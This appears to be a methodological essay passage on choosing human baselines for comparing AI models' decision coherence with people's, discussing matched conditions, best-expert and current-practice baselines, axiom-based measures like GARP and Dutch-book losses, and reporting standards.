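The argument for matching conditions is that if two tests differ only in the chooser, only the chooser can explain a difference in the scores. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, develops this argument with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is how they behave on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer than usual at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. They seem to know that objects fall, and they drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

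The same gap can arise in a coherence test. Someone with one stable ranking can violate GARP by misreading a price. If the test makes prices harder for a model to read than for people, the model's additional reading errors will look like incoherence.

Firestone, who writes mainly about image recognition, suggests three ways to make a comparison fair. Researchers can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Researchers took the second approach with an image-recognition program that labelled patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles and other objects. The labels seemed bizarre, but when people had to choose from the program's own list, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.

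In another experiment, people's accuracy at recognizing objects from small patches of photographs collapsed once the patches shrank past a certain size, while a program's accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and her colleagues used patches selected by testing the program, its accuracy collapsed too. In a later article, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues warn more generally that a human point of view can bias how researchers interpret such comparisons.

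Psychologists chose many of the standard coherence questions to expose human contradictions. A model may answer those consistently but contradict itself when two options swap places, a change that seems to affect people less. A balanced test would also include questions that expose models' contradictions.

Language models raise similar problems. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites Andrew Lampinen's 2024 case study of sentences with nested clauses as evidence that researchers need to match conditions carefully.

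### When people tire and forget

Some differences between people and models are hard to remove. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm doesn't tire over many trials, and that people can't set aside what they already know. Payment also has no clear counterpart for models. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promising models money made no significant difference on average, and argues that models cannot choose to try harder. That explanation may be too strong for models that reason in writing, since a prompt can change how much they write.

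Giving people and models the same instructions does not settle how much reasoning a model should be allowed so that it has the same chance to think as a person in a timed session. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 50 people with a range of models, all given the same instructions for a game. People played a graphical version in a one-hour live session, and 46 of them completed all 100 games. The models played in text. Some had to answer with a single token, some could first write up to 500 tokens of reasoning, and others were reasoning models. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people on the inference part of the task, but not on the sampling part.

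Memory is a good test of whether approximate matching is enough. People remember some of their earlier answers, so a researcher can run the model with and without a record of its own previous answers and check whether the human score falls between the two results. Suppose the model scores 0.90 without the record and 0.96 with it. If people average 0.98, they are ahead either way, so memory probably doesn't explain their lead. If they average 0.93, the researcher can't tell from this test whether people or the model are more consistent.

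Researchers can also change the test conditions for people, by showing them a list of their earlier choices or splitting a long test into short sessions. Useful matching is therefore possible, although it often produces a range instead of one number.

Firestone accepts that equal conditions are sometimes "impossible or undesirable". They are undesirable when the difference in conditions is part of what the researcher wants to study. A hospital that wants consistent decisions at the end of a night shift should not remove the effects of tiredness from its human score. Matched conditions are best for finding out what people and models are capable of, and less useful for predicting how either will do a job.

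### People at their best

If people answered quickly and had little reason to care, a model may beat them only because they didn't try hard. Using paid experts who have time to prepare and revise makes this explanation less likely and a win for the model more impressive.

Researchers risk holding machines to a standard that few people meet. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. Firestone's example is comparing a skilled person in favourable conditions with a machine in unfavourable ones.

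If the human baseline is people at their best, it is natural to test the model at its best too, with good instructions and time to reason. Both sides can nearly always do better with more preparation, attempts or money, so a fair comparison needs a common limit on at least one of these.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting a task, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field and wrote a short review of it. At least two experts attempted each task. The eight tasks measure skill at designing AI experiments, not coherence, but researchers could test coherence in a similar way.

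The experts and the models each had up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip, within 120 hours in total. They described their experiments to the same AI coding agent, which ran them without being told whether it was working for a person or a model. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main score compares the computing time the best expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. This is good evidence that the model used computing time more efficiently than well-prepared experts on these tasks. The comparison was also demanding for the model, because it set the best human attempt against the average of the model's runs.

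Beating the best human score doesn't show that the model exceeds human capacity, because another expert might have done better. If attempts vary along a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean attempt, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. A best-human score therefore depends on how many people the researchers hire. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their result is relative to their experts' skill, the tasks, the computing budget and the coding agent.

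The result also can't show how the model compares with researchers who use AI in their daily work, because the experts had to design their experiments without AI.

Another of their experiments shows why a baseline doesn't carry over to new conditions. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method from the models. The score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. No expert had attempted the tasks in this form, so the score of 0.54 measures a model that didn't know the scoring method against people who did. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat it as a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who didn't know the scoring method either.

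Whether the main contest was fair depends on which resource should be equal. The experts and models had the same computing time, but an average expert run cost $9,123 and an average run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a researcher could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to optimize the models' set-up. When they made Opus 5.0 write much more between experiments, it scored 1.38 times as high and cost 53 per cent more, although the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no improvement. A best-human baseline is fair to a model only if the researchers make a comparable effort to get the best out of the model.

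For budget choices, this standard also often sets a baseline that a model can equal but not beat. In the American sample that Chen and colleagues tested, 61 per cent of people had no GARP violations on risk, which gave them the maximum score of 1. If a researcher picked two people from the sample at random and kept the better score, it would be 1 about 85 per cent of the time. With three people, it would be 1 94 per cent of the time.

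### The people who do the work now

Someone deciding whether to give a job to a model needs to know what would happen otherwise. A bank whose loan officers handle 40 applications a day, with interruptions, should test those officers on ordinary cases, with their usual time and tools, including any AI they already use. It would learn little from comparing the model with a panel of rested experts it could never afford to employ.

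This principle can also justify a measure that would be wrong elsewhere. An insurance customer's price depends on which underwriter handles the case, so the 55 per cent difference between underwriters' quotes is part of the inconsistency that a single model would replace, even though it doesn't show that any one underwriter is inconsistent.

If the model would advise people instead of replacing them, the right comparison is between people's final decisions with and without its advice. Measuring only the model's coherence isn't enough, because a coherent model can still make people's decisions less coherent. Suppose an investor and a model each have a stable ranking, but the rankings differ. If the investor follows the advice on some days and ignores it on others, they may contradict themselves more than either would alone, as the shopper built from Ann's and Ben's purchases did.

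The obvious worry is that current practice is poor. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, argues that when AI outperforms people, the people's poor performance is often the striking part. He cites a comparison of ChatGPT with physicians who answered 195 questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the physicians'.

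How unfair it is to compare a chatbot with physicians answering strangers on a website depends on the claim. Those physicians are a weak baseline for medical advice in general, but the right one for a chatbot that would answer questions on the same website. Comparing a model with current practice can show whether it would be an improvement but not whether it would be good enough, so where current practice is poor, the model should also have to meet a minimum standard.

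### No people at all

Andrews argues that researchers can evaluate a model's rationality without human ratings or known right answers. He relies on representation theorems, such as Afriat's theorem about budgets, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some objective could explain them. A model that satisfies all the relevant axioms will pass any other test of that kind of rationality on the same answers, so human scores could not change the result. The method is also practical, because a computer can generate far more questions than people would be willing to answer.

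For probabilities, Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each dollar of total stakes:

L = the highest value, over all sets of bets, of the bettor's profit in the worst outcome.

The forecaster who gave both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance is a simple example. At those odds, a bettor can sell the forecaster two tickets for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying 50 cents if it doesn't. The bettor collects 60 cents and pays out 50 whatever the weather, making a profit of 10 cents on total stakes of $1. No set of bets with the same total stakes guarantees more, so L is 0.10, compared with 0 for a coherent forecaster.

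The axioms don't determine how serious 0.10 is, and researchers must also choose which axioms to require. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because the chance of red in the second urn would have to be both below and above 50 per cent. Subjective expected utility, the standard theory for choices with unknown chances, therefore rules it out. A weaker theory allows it by letting people consider several probabilities and judge each bet by the one least favourable to it.

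Andrews notes that some people might want this kind of caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. He also reports that Tak and colleagues found it in language models, so the choice of theory could change how coherent those models appear. He answers that researchers can choose weaker axioms where the stronger ones are too narrow.

Human evidence may help to decide what counts as a mistake, rather than provide a score for the model to beat. The corrections people make after reflection support the rule against cycles more clearly than the rules about combining chances.

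The axioms work well as a standard for testing whether a model contradicts itself or whether training has reduced its contradictions. They can't support a claim that the model is better or worse than people, because that comparison requires human data.

### Several conditions and the full spread

Another option is to report several baselines, since readers have different questions, and let each reader use the relevant one. This requires documenting each baseline well. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concludes that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Its checklist covers how researchers design and carry out a human baseline and what they report.

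McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and say that much of the standard would apply to other subjects. For a human baseline, a report should give:

- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them;
- statistics on how the people performed, and how their test differed from the AI's;
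- how the researchers elicited the people's performance.

In a coherence study, the last item would include payment, time and any chance to revise. A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another comparison. A study that relies on the axioms could use random choosers as that comparison. The standard also covers the AI evaluation, including the exact model version, the number of runs, the margin of error and results under other testing conditions.

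Reporting has fallen short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Even good reporting doesn't guarantee a good baseline, because the standard covers what researchers disclose, not how good their tests are.

Ying and colleagues argue for reporting the whole distribution of human answers. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks that each had one official answer per question. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent when judging whether a remark was supportive. A score based on the official answers would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model responds as people do.

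They also explain why a model shouldn't reproduce the variation among people by contradicting itself. Different people give different answers, but each person's answers tend to be consistent with one another. When a model that represents a population plays one member of that population, it should be about as consistent as a real individual. Ying and colleagues limit their advice to tests of whether AI is human-like, and say that it may not suit tests against the best human experts.

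A company that reports every comparison can still put whichever one flatters its model in the headline. Authors can reduce this risk by naming their main baseline, and the claim it should support, before they collect the data. Cost is a smaller obstacle for budget tests than for expert work. At $6 each, the basic payments to all 347 Americans in the GPT-3.5 comparison came to about $2,100, less than a quarter of the average cost of one expert run in the study by Jaffe and Sherburn.

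### Four claims about one score

Suppose a model scores 0.95 on the CCEI in a standard test with 25 budgets and two risky assets. The table shows the baseline needed for each of four claims.

| Claim about the model | Baseline needed | What the 0.95 shows |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrational | The axioms, plus random choosers to show how demanding the test is | It contradicted itself, though not badly |
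| It is less consistent than a typical user | The median score of its actual users, in ordinary conditions and the same format | True if they resemble the American sample, false if they resemble the Dutch panel |
| It is fit to replace a professional | The professionals who do the job now, on real cases | Almost nothing |
| It exceeds human capacity | Many well-prepared people with pay and time to revise, on a test hard enough that they don't get perfect scores | False on this test, since many people score 1 |

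Showing that the model is irrational doesn't require a human baseline, because any score below 1 means that its choices violate GARP. But a score of 1 would show only that the index detected no contradiction in these 25 choices, not that the model is rational.

The median matters more than the mean for the claim about a typical user. The Dutch panel's median was 0.930, so the model would be more consistent than most of the panel. The American sample had a mean of 0.980 on risk, but its median was 1 because more than half of its members had no violations. Neither group is likely to match the users of a particular product, so a company making this claim should test its own users.

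To support the claim that a model can replace a professional, researchers would have to give real cases to both the model and the current staff, then repeat some of them later without warning to see whether the decisions stayed the same. They would also need to check how good the decisions were, because a loan officer who rejects every application is perfectly consistent.

No score on this test could support the claim about human capacity, because people already reach the maximum. Researchers would need a harder test, perhaps with more goods or more complicated descriptions. They would also have to give people the preparation and payment that Jaffe and Sherburn gave their experts, and recruit enough people that adding one more would be unlikely to change the result. Even then, a higher score for the model would show only that it was more consistent than those people on that kind of choice.
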